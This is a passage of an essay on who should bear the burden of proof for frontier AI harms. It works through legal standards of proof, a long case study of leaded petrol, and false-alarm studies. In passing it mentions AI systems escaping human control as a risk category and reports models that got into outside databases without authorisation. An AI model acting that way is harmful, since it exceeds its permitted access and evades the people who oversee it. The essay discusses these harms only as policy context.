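# The burden of proof for AI harms when the evidence is incomplete

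## What a burden of proof is and who can carry it for AI

A burden of proof is the duty to show that something is true, and the party with that duty loses if it fails. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt, and a defendant who proves nothing can still go free. Regulators use burdens of proof too. In most countries, a company must show an authority that a new medicine works and is safe enough before selling it, though it can generally sell a new armchair without first proving anything to anyone.

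Experts still dispute the dangers of artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some of the harms people fear from these models have already happened, and others may never happen. Somebody has to decide whether a developer must show that a model is safe enough, or whether regulators, courts and critics must show that it is dangerous. This choice often determines the outcome when the evidence is incomplete, though it would hardly matter if the evidence were complete.

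### The four parts of a burden

Andrew Ondecko mined coal for 31 years and then claimed benefits for black lung disease. A judge at the Department of Labor found the evidence on each side equally strong and awarded the benefits, because the department's "true doubt" rule resolved ties in the claimant's favor. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule because the federal statute on agency procedure requires whoever asks for an order to prove the case for it. Under the Court's ruling, the same evenly balanced evidence meant that Ondecko's claim failed.

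The department had defended its rule by arguing that "burden of proof" in the statute meant only a duty to produce some evidence. The Court disagreed, using "burden of proof" for the duty to persuade and "burden of production" for the duty to supply evidence. A legislature can assign these duties to different parties. For example, it can require an AI developer to run tests and hand over the results, but still require the regulator to persuade a court that the model is dangerous.

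Ondecko also had help from a presumption, a fact that a tribunal takes as true until the other side rebuts it. Once a miner with at least ten years in the mines had shown that he had the disease, the law presumed that the work had caused it. Ondecko therefore did not have to prove causation, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three usual standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which puts almost all of that risk on society. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for allegations of fraud and for deportation, among other things.

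Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard of proof for such cases. It found "more likely than not" too weak because a wrongly confined person loses so much. But it also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet it.

AI has the same difficulty. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A law that required proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt would therefore probably amount to a ban, while a law that required the same standard of proof for danger could allow companies to sell almost any system.

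The last part is the default, which is what happens while nobody has shown anything either way. In court, the default follows from the burden. Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008) that a fact either happened or it did not, and if the party with the burden fails to prove it, the law treats it as not having happened. Products are different because they can be sold or withheld while people argue about the evidence. A rule could require developers to prove safety but let them sell until the authority decides, so a developer with a weak case would gain from a slow authority. Premarket approval has the opposite default, barring sales until the authority accepts the evidence.

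### One model, one trial, opposite outcomes

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that biologists suspect could help an amateur make a virus. Nobody has seen it do so, and the only good evidence is one experiment.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

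That result offers little reassurance, because nine successes can establish very little. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI hindering amateurs and also with AI more than doubling their chances. The researchers then pooled data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the fact. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. A log-normal curve fitted to that interval gives the same 78%, and puts the probability that AI at least doubled success at about 7%.

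This example assumes those figures hold for the imagined model, which is generous to its developer because the trial used models from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. It also treats "nearly certain" as 95%, a number chosen for illustration because courts attach no agreed figure to reasonable doubt.

| Who must show what, and how strongly | If the danger is any help at all (78% likely) | If the danger is a doubling (about 7% likely) |
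|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show danger, more likely than not | Refused | Released |
| Developer must show no danger, more likely than not | Refused | Released |
| Regulator must show danger, nearly certain | Released | Released |
| Developer must show no danger, nearly certain | Refused | Refused |

If the standard is "more likely than not", who has the burden makes no difference here, because it matters only in a tie, like Ondecko's. If the standard is 95%, who has the burden decides the outcome here. In general, if the standard is a probability *s* (at least one half), who has the burden decides every case in which the probability of danger is between 1 − *s* and *s*. For a 95% standard, that range is 5% to 95%, which probably includes many of the serious disputes about frontier AI.

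The columns also matter, because "dangerous" could mean any help or a great deal of help. A rule that doesn't define the term leaves much of the decision open.

Somebody had to pay for the trial and run it, and without a duty of production perhaps nobody would have. If critics have the burden of proof, as the industry physician Robert Kehoe wanted for leaded petrol in 1925, the developer wins by default when there is no evidence, so it has little reason to commission a study that could only hurt it. If the developer has the burden, a lack of evidence means refusal, so the developer has a strong reason to gather some.

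A developer can also release a model with added safeguards, instead of withholding it or releasing it as it is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other developers did much the same that year. In effect, these companies took on the burden of showing that their models were harmless, and added protection when they could not meet it. But they did so largely under their own policies, which they can rewrite.

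### Control before release and liability after harm

Everything above assumes that someone checks the model before its release. The alternative is liability, under which the developer can sell the model by default but must pay for any damage it causes. The injured person has to sue, and usually has to prove both the injury and its cause.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anybody would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. In his formal model from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators set the wrong level of precaution because they know too little, and companies take too little care because they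 might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using liability and regulation together generally works better than using either alone.

For AI, some of these factors favour liability and others weigh against it. Developers know far more than regulators do, which favours liability because a company that expects to pay for harm will act on what it knows. But an engineered epidemic could cost more than any company owns. Lawsuits may also fail because it is unclear who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is split among the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, the organisations that deploy it and the users.

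*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws a different conclusion from the same gap in knowledge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper argues that it is more efficient to make developers identify adequate safety practices themselves, because they have more information, have it earlier, and have some know-how that is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. This seems right, and it narrows Shavell's point. A regulator's ignorance is a good reason not to write detailed safety rules, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to show that their systems are safe enough.

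### Harms that are uncertain, delayed or diffuse

How hard it is to meet a burden of proof depends on the harm. An uncertain harm is one that may never happen. Help with biological weapons is an example, because people can measure a model's ability to help but not an actual attack. Following the first international report of January 2025, Bommasani and colleagues separated risks with established evidence, such as scams and fake intimate images, from risks with "unclear but growing evidence", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and AI systems escaping human control. Some experts expected large-scale harm from the second group within months, while others thought it was decades away.

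A harm can quickly stop being uncertain. Hacking by AI models went from a forecast to recorded incidents in under a year and a half. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without authorisation.

A delayed harm may be under way for years before it shows. Children who do their schoolwork with a chatbot may develop different skills and habits from children who do not, and early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Few long-term studies exist because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and nobody can yet have followed its users for ten years. By the time such a study is finished, the model the children used will be long out of use. The default matters most for harms like this because it applies during all the years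 of waiting.

Diffuse harm is small for each person but spread over many people, so no single case proves it. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as models without that tuning. A user who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether a less friendly model would have given a better one, and hardly anyone will sue over it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers, and the developer is the one who has the logs.

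One harm can have more than one of these properties. Lost skills in children, for example, would be delayed and diffuse, and are also uncertain. According to the report, companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". Developers therefore have the least reason to look, unprompted, for the harms that are hardest to prove.

### The evidence dilemma and who holds the evidence

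Governments have to decide whether to act on these harms before the evidence is complete, which the international report calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report's first edition warned that by the time that evidence arrives, a sudden leap in capabilities could have made some risks impossible to mitigate.

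A burden of proof largely determines, before any particular case arises, whether a government acts early or waits. If critics must prove danger to a high standard, the government has chosen to wait, even if it calls its policy balanced. If developers must prove safety, it has chosen to act early and accept some false alarms, meaning restrictions on things that would have been harmless. Whichever rule is in place applies while researchers are still debating how much evidence AI policy should wait for.

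The dilemma would also be milder if evidence came in faster, which depends partly on who has to produce it. Developers know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Outsiders can rarely check by building their own model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The companies also have in-house systems more capable than anything they sell. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, aims to get more evidence from the companies.

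Even outsiders invited to examine a developer may be unable to publish all their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A rule requiring developers to produce evidence therefore has to specify who gets to see it as well as who must supply it.

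METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR about how to interpret it. Developers are best able to produce evidence about their models, but on some questions they may be no better able than anyone else to prove the answer.

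## Leaded petrol: what happened when critics had to prove harm

For roughly half a century, anyone in the United States who wanted lead out of petrol had to prove that it was hurting the public, while oil companies kept selling leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the manufacturers, proposed this arrangement in May 1925. Another doctor at the same meeting proposed the reverse, that the industry should have to prove leaded petrol safe, so the case nearly allows a direct comparison of two burdens of proof on the same evidence.

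### The poisonings and the halt in sales

In early car engines, some of the fuel burned far too fast. This "knock" could damage the engine and kept engineers from building more efficient ones. In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock at a dose of about one part in 1,300. Petrol containing it went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the fuel as "Ethyl" and left the word "lead" off the label.

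The undiluted lead additive poisoned the men who made it. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other in October 1924, and another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. At a DuPont plant in the same state, workers called one building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. By May 1925, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings across three companies' plants.

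New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl stopped selling it on 5 May 1925. That date comes from the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), which describes the halt as voluntary. Rosner and Markowitz date the halt to the end of a conference held later that month. The order of events matters because it shows that Ethyl, not the federal government, decided whether sales continued. No federal authority had told Ethyl to stop, so it needed no federal permission to start again.

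### Two rules in one room

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called the conference for 20 May 1925. He opened by telling the delegates that no federal law would let him restrict tetraethyl lead, even if it turned out to injure the public. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) is a verbatim record of the day.

Most delegates agreed that careful management could make the factories reasonably safe, but they disagreed about the exhaust. Joseph Aub of Harvard Medical School calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. His figure fits the usual dose of about three grams of lead per gallon and the 15 billion gallons a year that Americans were about to burn. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated that a man working in heavy New York traffic would breathe in half a milligram of lead a day.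 One authority of the time thought that twice that amount would almost certainly cause poisoning.

Kehoe answered that if anyone could show an "actual hazard" to the public, distribution would be "discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, a material so useful for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions".

The case for waiting was stronger than it now looks. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it might let cars travel 50% further on a gallon. The government feared at the time that oil would run short. "We can not quite act on a remote probability," Howard said. After more than two years of sales, health officials in Ohio and Detroit had looked for illness among people who handled the fuel and found none.

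M. de M. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, had examined 49 men with suspected tetraethyl lead poisoning. Some had lead in their stools but no symptoms, so he suspected that other people had been poisoned unnoticed. He proposed reversing Kehoe's rule by withholding the fuel "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Aub also wanted proof of safety first, because the effects would be so diffuse. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that nobody can control a whole country the way an employer can control a factory.

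Touart's rule moved the burden of proof to the company and changed the default from sale to no sale. But it kept a very high standard. Kehoe had said only that a hazard must be "shown", which Touart took to mean shown conclusively. In 1925 nobody could have proved conclusively that exhaust lead was poisoning the public, or that it was not. Whichever side had the burden would therefore have lost, as happens with most uncertain dangers when the standard is near certainty.

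Kehoe also did not say who would judge whether a hazard was "actual", how large it had to be, or who had to look for it. His promise was not binding, much like the AI companies' own safety policies.

### A test that needed the exposure

David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought the day's evidence had established that there was a hazard, but nobody knew how great it was. He said the only way to find out was to study a large number of people very carefully while their neighbours were using the fuel.

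This was difficult for the critics, since they could measure the harm only by letting it happen. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene used this against them, arguing that a committee could learn nothing about filling stations if nobody was distributing leaded petrol to them. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, replied that researchers could study the people already using leaded petrol without it going back on sale everywhere.

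Emerson and New York State's health commissioner had drafted a resolution that asked the Surgeon General to appoint an expert committee and said that distribution should stop until the committee reported. Ethyl's representatives objected, although sales had already stopped. Howard said he was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake, but he would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates eventually agreed unanimously on a text that praised Ethyl's decision to suspend sales "temporarily". Ethyl gave up a few months of sales but kept the right to decide when to resume them.

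The delegates did resolve that only public money should pay for the committee's investigation, after several of them had complained about who was paying for research. General Motors had funded a study by the US Bureau of Mines, and Rosner and Markowitz found that a later version of the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication.

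### Two years of exposure, 252 men

The committee's seven members, who included Edsall, had about seven months. Some customers in south-western Ohio were still using their stocks of the additive, so the committee could study exposed people while general sales were suspended, as Emerson had suggested. Its investigators examined 252 men.

| Men examined | Number | Contact with lead |
|---|---|---|
| City employees who drove for work | 36 | Ordinary petrol |
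| Utility employees who drove for work | 77 | Leaded petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded petrol |
| Workers in two other industries | 61 | Heavy lead dust |

The design was careful for its time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a number, and the other examiners did not know which group he belonged to. They measured the lead in his stools, looked for the stippled red blood cells that lead can cause, and tested his forearm strength. The men who worked in lead dust served as a check on the methods, because an examination that missed poisoning among them would have been worthless.

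The examinations found poisoning among the dust workers, but no decisive sign of it among the men who drove with leaded petrol or handled it. Drivers who used leaded petrol had practically the same amount of lead in their stools as drivers who did not. But dust from the Dayton garage that served leaded cars contained between 3.4 and 22.5 milligrams of lead per gram, compared with about 2 or less in the garage that did not.

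In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that suitable regulations controlled it. The committee did not say that the fuel was safe, but the press widely reported that it had, as Nriagu (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

The study could not have justified that. Even if none of the 134 men who used or handled leaded petrol was being poisoned, the true rate among all men exposed this way could still have been around 2%. Burnham had told the conference that about 750,000 drivers, garage hands and pump attendants would be exposed at work, and 2% of them is 15,000 people. The investigators examined no women or children. They pointed out that their negative result held only for about two years of exposure, because the typical man had used the fuel no longer than that.

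The committee members warned that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead they had observed could result in poisoning in susceptible people, or in chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

The government never did the further studies that the committee had recommended. Kehoe later explained that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, further studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Public Health Service's supervision. Sales resumed in June 1926. The committee had in effect recommended a middle course between Kehoe's rule and Touart's, in which companies could sell leaded petrol while the government kept looking for harm. But the companies' right to sell did not depend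 on the government's studies, so sales continued without them.

### The company that paid for the evidence

Ethyl and its owners paid for a great deal of research, even though a lack of evidence worked in their favour. They equipped a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and paid nearly all of his salary; the university contributed a dollar a year. The laboratory was named after Charles Kettering of General Motors. Kehoe once told the university's president that the Kettering Laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

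Paying for research made sense for Ethyl because a city or state could always ban the fuel again, and a company with its own data could answer critics who had none. The critics had the burden of persuading everyone that leaded petrol was harmful, but Ethyl produced almost all the evidence.

Nriagu calls the result the Kehoe paradigm, or "show me the data". Under it, the benefits of lead counted as facts and the harms as conjecture until somebody proved them. He draws on Alan Loeb, a historian of the controversy, who noticed that Ethyl did well whether or not lead was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proving so would take a long time, during which the public would suffer the harm.

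Herbert Needleman, a paediatric researcher, gives a similar account in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). He writes that virtually all the money for lead research over about 50 years came from industry, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman's work on lead in children's teeth had brought him into conflict with the industry, so he was not a neutral historian. But Kehoe himself told the Senate in 1966 that companies making or distributing lead additives had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population.

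### Why lead looked natural

To find out whether leaded petrol puts lead into people, researchers need to compare exposed people with unexposed ones, but Kehoe never found anyone who was unexposed.

Kehoe's first comparison group worked at the Dayton plant but did not handle tetraethyl lead. He found lead in them and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that anyone working in that plant was probably contaminated, so Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any such factory. He found lead in the villagers too and took this as confirmation. But they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured himself and dismissed.

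Other scientists had already doubted Kehoe's comparisons at the 1925 conference. He reported lead in ten men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, a city where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub said his own group had found none in the stools and urine of ordinary people. Edsall concluded that Kehoe had overlooked some exposure or made a technical error, and that his results could not be accepted. Kehoe's supposedly unexposed laboratory animals had also absorbed lead, because the storerooms had overflowed and returned cans of the concentrated fluid were in the animals' room.

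Like Kehoe, the 1926 committee found lead in people with no known exposure. It tested ten such members of the government laboratory's staff, and every sample contained some. Lead came from many sources besides petrol. The mistake was to infer that lead in the body was natural because nearly everybody had it, and therefore harmless.

Kehoe built a broader theory on this. He argued from experiments on volunteers that the body soon excretes as much lead as it takes in, and that poisoning starts only above a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for young children. If all of that was right, a little more lead from exhausts would do no harm. Critics could hardly test the theory without a laboratory of their own.

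### Patterson's cleaner measurements

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was measuring forms of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth. He kept finding far more lead than theory predicted, and traced the excess to his chemicals and surroundings.

Lead from a laboratory's air, water and chemicals gets into every sample. This hardly matters when a sample already contains a lot of lead, but when it contains very little, the stray lead can make a clean sample look much like a polluted one. Patterson filtered the air in his laboratory, purified the water and chemicals, and had his staff wear gowns and masks. He could then measure amounts of lead that other laboratories could not distinguish from their own contamination.

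He also found better comparisons in the remains of people who had died before the Iron Age and in tuna from deep in the Pacific. Greenland's ice gave him a record of the air, because each year's snow traps particles from the air and is then buried by the next year's. By slicing and dating cores of the ice, he could trace how lead in the atmosphere rose with industry, starting from snow that fell before there were factories to contaminate it.

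Patterson concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. He estimated that the air had once contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while city air in the 1960s contained more than 1, about 2,000 times as much. He proposed calling the levels found in ordinary Americans "typical" instead of "normal".

The choice of baseline could change the conclusion. Patterson later told the Senate that blood contained 0.17 parts per million of lead in American cities and 0.11 outside them. Someone who treated rural people as the unexposed group would find that city life raised blood lead by about half. Compared with the level Patterson considered natural, both groups were heavily contaminated and the difference between them was minor.

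Patterson published his argument in a medical journal in 1965. Kehoe was one of the reviewers and recommended publication, partly so that Patterson would "display these faults" in public. By Patterson's account, representatives of Ethyl then visited him and offered research money for favourable results, which he refused. Afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman reports this from a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, but the letter does not prove why the contracts ended.

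### The Senate hearings of 1966

In June 1966 both men testified to a Senate subcommittee on pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie. Surgeon General William Stewart, who spoke before them, said there was evidence that low levels of lead could do subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women.

Kehoe told the senators that nobody had studied any other air pollution problem as intensively as lead, and that the evidence that there was no present hazard was now better than ever. Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level that caused obvious poisoning. Kehoe replied, "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am." He said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

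Kehoe was probably right that he had the most experience, because his sponsors had paid for most of the research, which shows how the burden of proof had worked. He also said that Cincinnati's air contained less lead than before, despite the extra cars. Needleman replies that Kehoe's early samples came disproportionately from industrial districts, which alone might explain the fall.

Patterson testified a week later. He said a national network of air monitors showed lead rising in Cincinnati. He argued that the body responds to lead by degrees, so people are not simply poisoned or well, and that the illness doctors recognised was only the extreme end. When Muskie asked whether it was sensible to separate natural levels of lead from typical ones, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He accused public health agencies of abandoning their duty by working with the industry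 to decide whether its product was dangerous.

Neither man had proof that exhaust lead was making particular people ill, but Patterson had shown that the main reason for thinking it harmless was mistaken. Although this was not enough to stop sales under Kehoe's rule, it removed the reassurance that had made the rule tolerable, and the government began to pay attention.

### How long it took to remove the lead

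By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times the amount that had worried Aub. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that 90% of American petrol was leaded from 1930 to 1976.

The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and a federal court upheld them in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* in 1976 without requiring proof of actual harm. Sales of leaded petrol fell partly because of the health evidence, but also because lead ruins catalytic converters, so new cars increasingly needed unleaded petrol. The agency cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. A full ban for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

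Leaded fuel is still sold for small piston-engined aircraft, including in the United States. At the 1925 conference, a Navy officer asked for aviation to be exempt from any restrictions on leaded fuel. He had recently flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt no bad effects.

Nearly 73 years passed between the first sale of leaded petrol and the American ban. Touart's rule might have prevented most of the exposure, but it would also have had drawbacks. Nobody could have shown conclusively that the fuel was not poisonous, so the rule would have worked as a ban. In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of the lead industry, fairly complained that people who wanted lead proved safe never defined "proof". He then called ignorance "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions", although the industry had by then been researching for half a century.

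### Lead was an unusually easy case

The leaded petrol story does not apply directly to every new technology, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Edsall told the conference that it could draw on at least 100 years of observations, since the exhaust contained plain lead rather than a new substance. A regulator in 1925 could therefore have presumed that airborne lead was harmful until the company showed otherwise, much as the law presumed that mining had caused a miner's black lung. A regulator facing a new AI model has no comparable body of medical evidence to justify such a presumption.

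Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the companies chose lead over other viable ways to stop engine knock. Kettering told the 1925 conference that alcohol and benzol, a coal product made up mostly of benzene, also worked, but that the ordinary fuel supply could not provide the same result. According to Howard, benzol blends made up 70% of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923. But benzol was also poisonous, and Massachusetts had restricted its use in factories. A ban on lead would therefore have meant weaker engines, more use of another poison, or a search for something better.

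Hamilton wanted a search for a substitute for lead. She reminded the delegates that Britain had replaced a toxic varnish used on its warplanes during the First World War, after only 12 deaths. People lose much less from a ban when a substitute is readily available. The lead case therefore most strongly supports putting the burden of proof on the seller when there is already good reason to suspect harm and people can get most of the benefit another way.

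### Counting the false alarms

Leaded petrol is famous because it went badly wrong. Anybody who chooses a burden of proof by studying famous disasters will see many missed harms and few false alarms, because a product that regulators wrongly kept off the market attracts much less attention. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) had this problem, since all of its cases were missed harms. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, but received no suitable ones.

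*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second volume, responds to critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the risk analyst John Graham, who argued that precaution leads governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks and lose real benefits. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation.

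They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the science, they looked first at international expert panels, then at national agencies, and at individual studies only where neither had reviewed the question.

Four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return, but the disease did not come back. In 1976 it started a programme to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The programme vaccinated about 40 million people before it ended, and some died as a result. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that people wrongly believed caused cancer in humans. In the fourth case, regulators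 were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. The science was unsettled in another third. The rest failed for other reasons, for instance because no government had acted or because the critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not establish their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They showed that critics of regulation had often been careless with their examples, since only 4 of the 88 alleged false alarms held up. But that rate does not measure how often precautionary rules are mistaken, which would require a sample of all such rules, including the ones nobody complained about.

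Their definition also sets a burden of proof. An alarm counts as false only if somebody can show with high confidence that there was no danger, so every unsettled case is left out. If all of the unsettled cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to about 33. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 4. Kehoe treated missing evidence of harm as a reason to keep selling. Hansen and Tickner do something similar but milder in the other direction, since they do not count a rule as a mistake until somebody proves that it was unnecessary.

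Some harms from excessive fear fall outside the definition. Public alarm over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, which exposed them to measles. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because no government restricted the vaccine, which is fair in a study of regulation.

Of the four confirmed cases, the extra maize and the mass vaccination did not involve making a seller prove that a product was safe, and saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. Only food irradiation resembles what Touart wanted for leaded petrol, because the authorities held it back until they were satisfied that it was safe. The delay would have harmed people who caught food poisoning that irradiation could have prevented. They could not have known that the delay had harmed them, just as a child in 1950 could not have known that traffic fumes were harming her.

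## Stating what must be shown and what happens if it is not

In 1925 Robert Kehoe offered to stop the sale of leaded petrol if anyone could show an "actual hazard", but he never said how much harm would count as one. Someone drafting an AI rule can easily make the same mistake, because people disagree even more about what "dangerous" means for a model than for a fuel. The drafter has to state a claim that evidence could support or undermine, and say what happens to the model if nobody can support it.

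### Four claims a rule can demand

| Claim | Who usually has to show what | Likely result when evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Regulator or critic shows the danger | Release |
| The model adds risk beyond existing tools | Regulator or critic shows the difference | Release, even more often |
| Nobody can rule out a dangerous capability | Critic gives a credible reason for doubt, and developer has to remove it | Added safeguards, or no release |
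| The risk is below a stated limit | Developer shows that it is | No release, or release on conditions |

Requiring a regulator to prove that a model is dangerous works fairly well for harms that have already happened, because the regulator can point to the victims. For harms that nobody has seen yet, the developer usually wins, as the leaded gasoline company Ethyl did for half a century.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people already face from existing tools. If a search engine gives a would-be attacker the same instructions, withholding the model protects nobody. For this reason, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing AI models with existing technologies such as search engines. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the comparison group likewise had internet access.

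But marginal risk is harder to show than danger. A critic has to estimate how much harm people could do with the model and how much they could do without it, and errors in both estimates affect the difference between them. If the two estimates are independent and equally uncertain, the difference is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote him in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and point out that forecasts of marginal risk will always be speculative to some degree. Casado's condition could therefore postpone new rules indefinitely.

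The result also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines and sometimes compare their models with competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing. If a rule let each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already on sale, the risk could more than double after eight releases, even though every developer had complied. Kehoe had a similar problem when he looked for people without lead in their bodies and found none.

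Fixing the baseline at a particular date would show how much risk has accumulated since then. But the baseline would go out of date, because refusing a new model achieves little if everyone can already download an equally dangerous one. A regulator probably also needs to compare the new model with those already available, to see what a refusal would achieve.

A rule can instead apply whenever nobody can rule out a dangerous capability. The critic then needs only a credible reason for suspicion, and the developer loses if it cannot answer. Since nobody can rule anything out completely, the drafter has to say how much doubt is tolerable. The consequence matters a great deal, because requiring extra safeguards on every doubtful model might be sensible, but banning every doubtful model would stop nearly all of them.

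The last claim, that risk is below a stated limit, is about harm, not just what a model can do. A highly capable model with good safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one with none. Companies mostly avoid stating a risk limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that companies should state the maximum risk they will accept and set thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

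### Requiring developers to show safety

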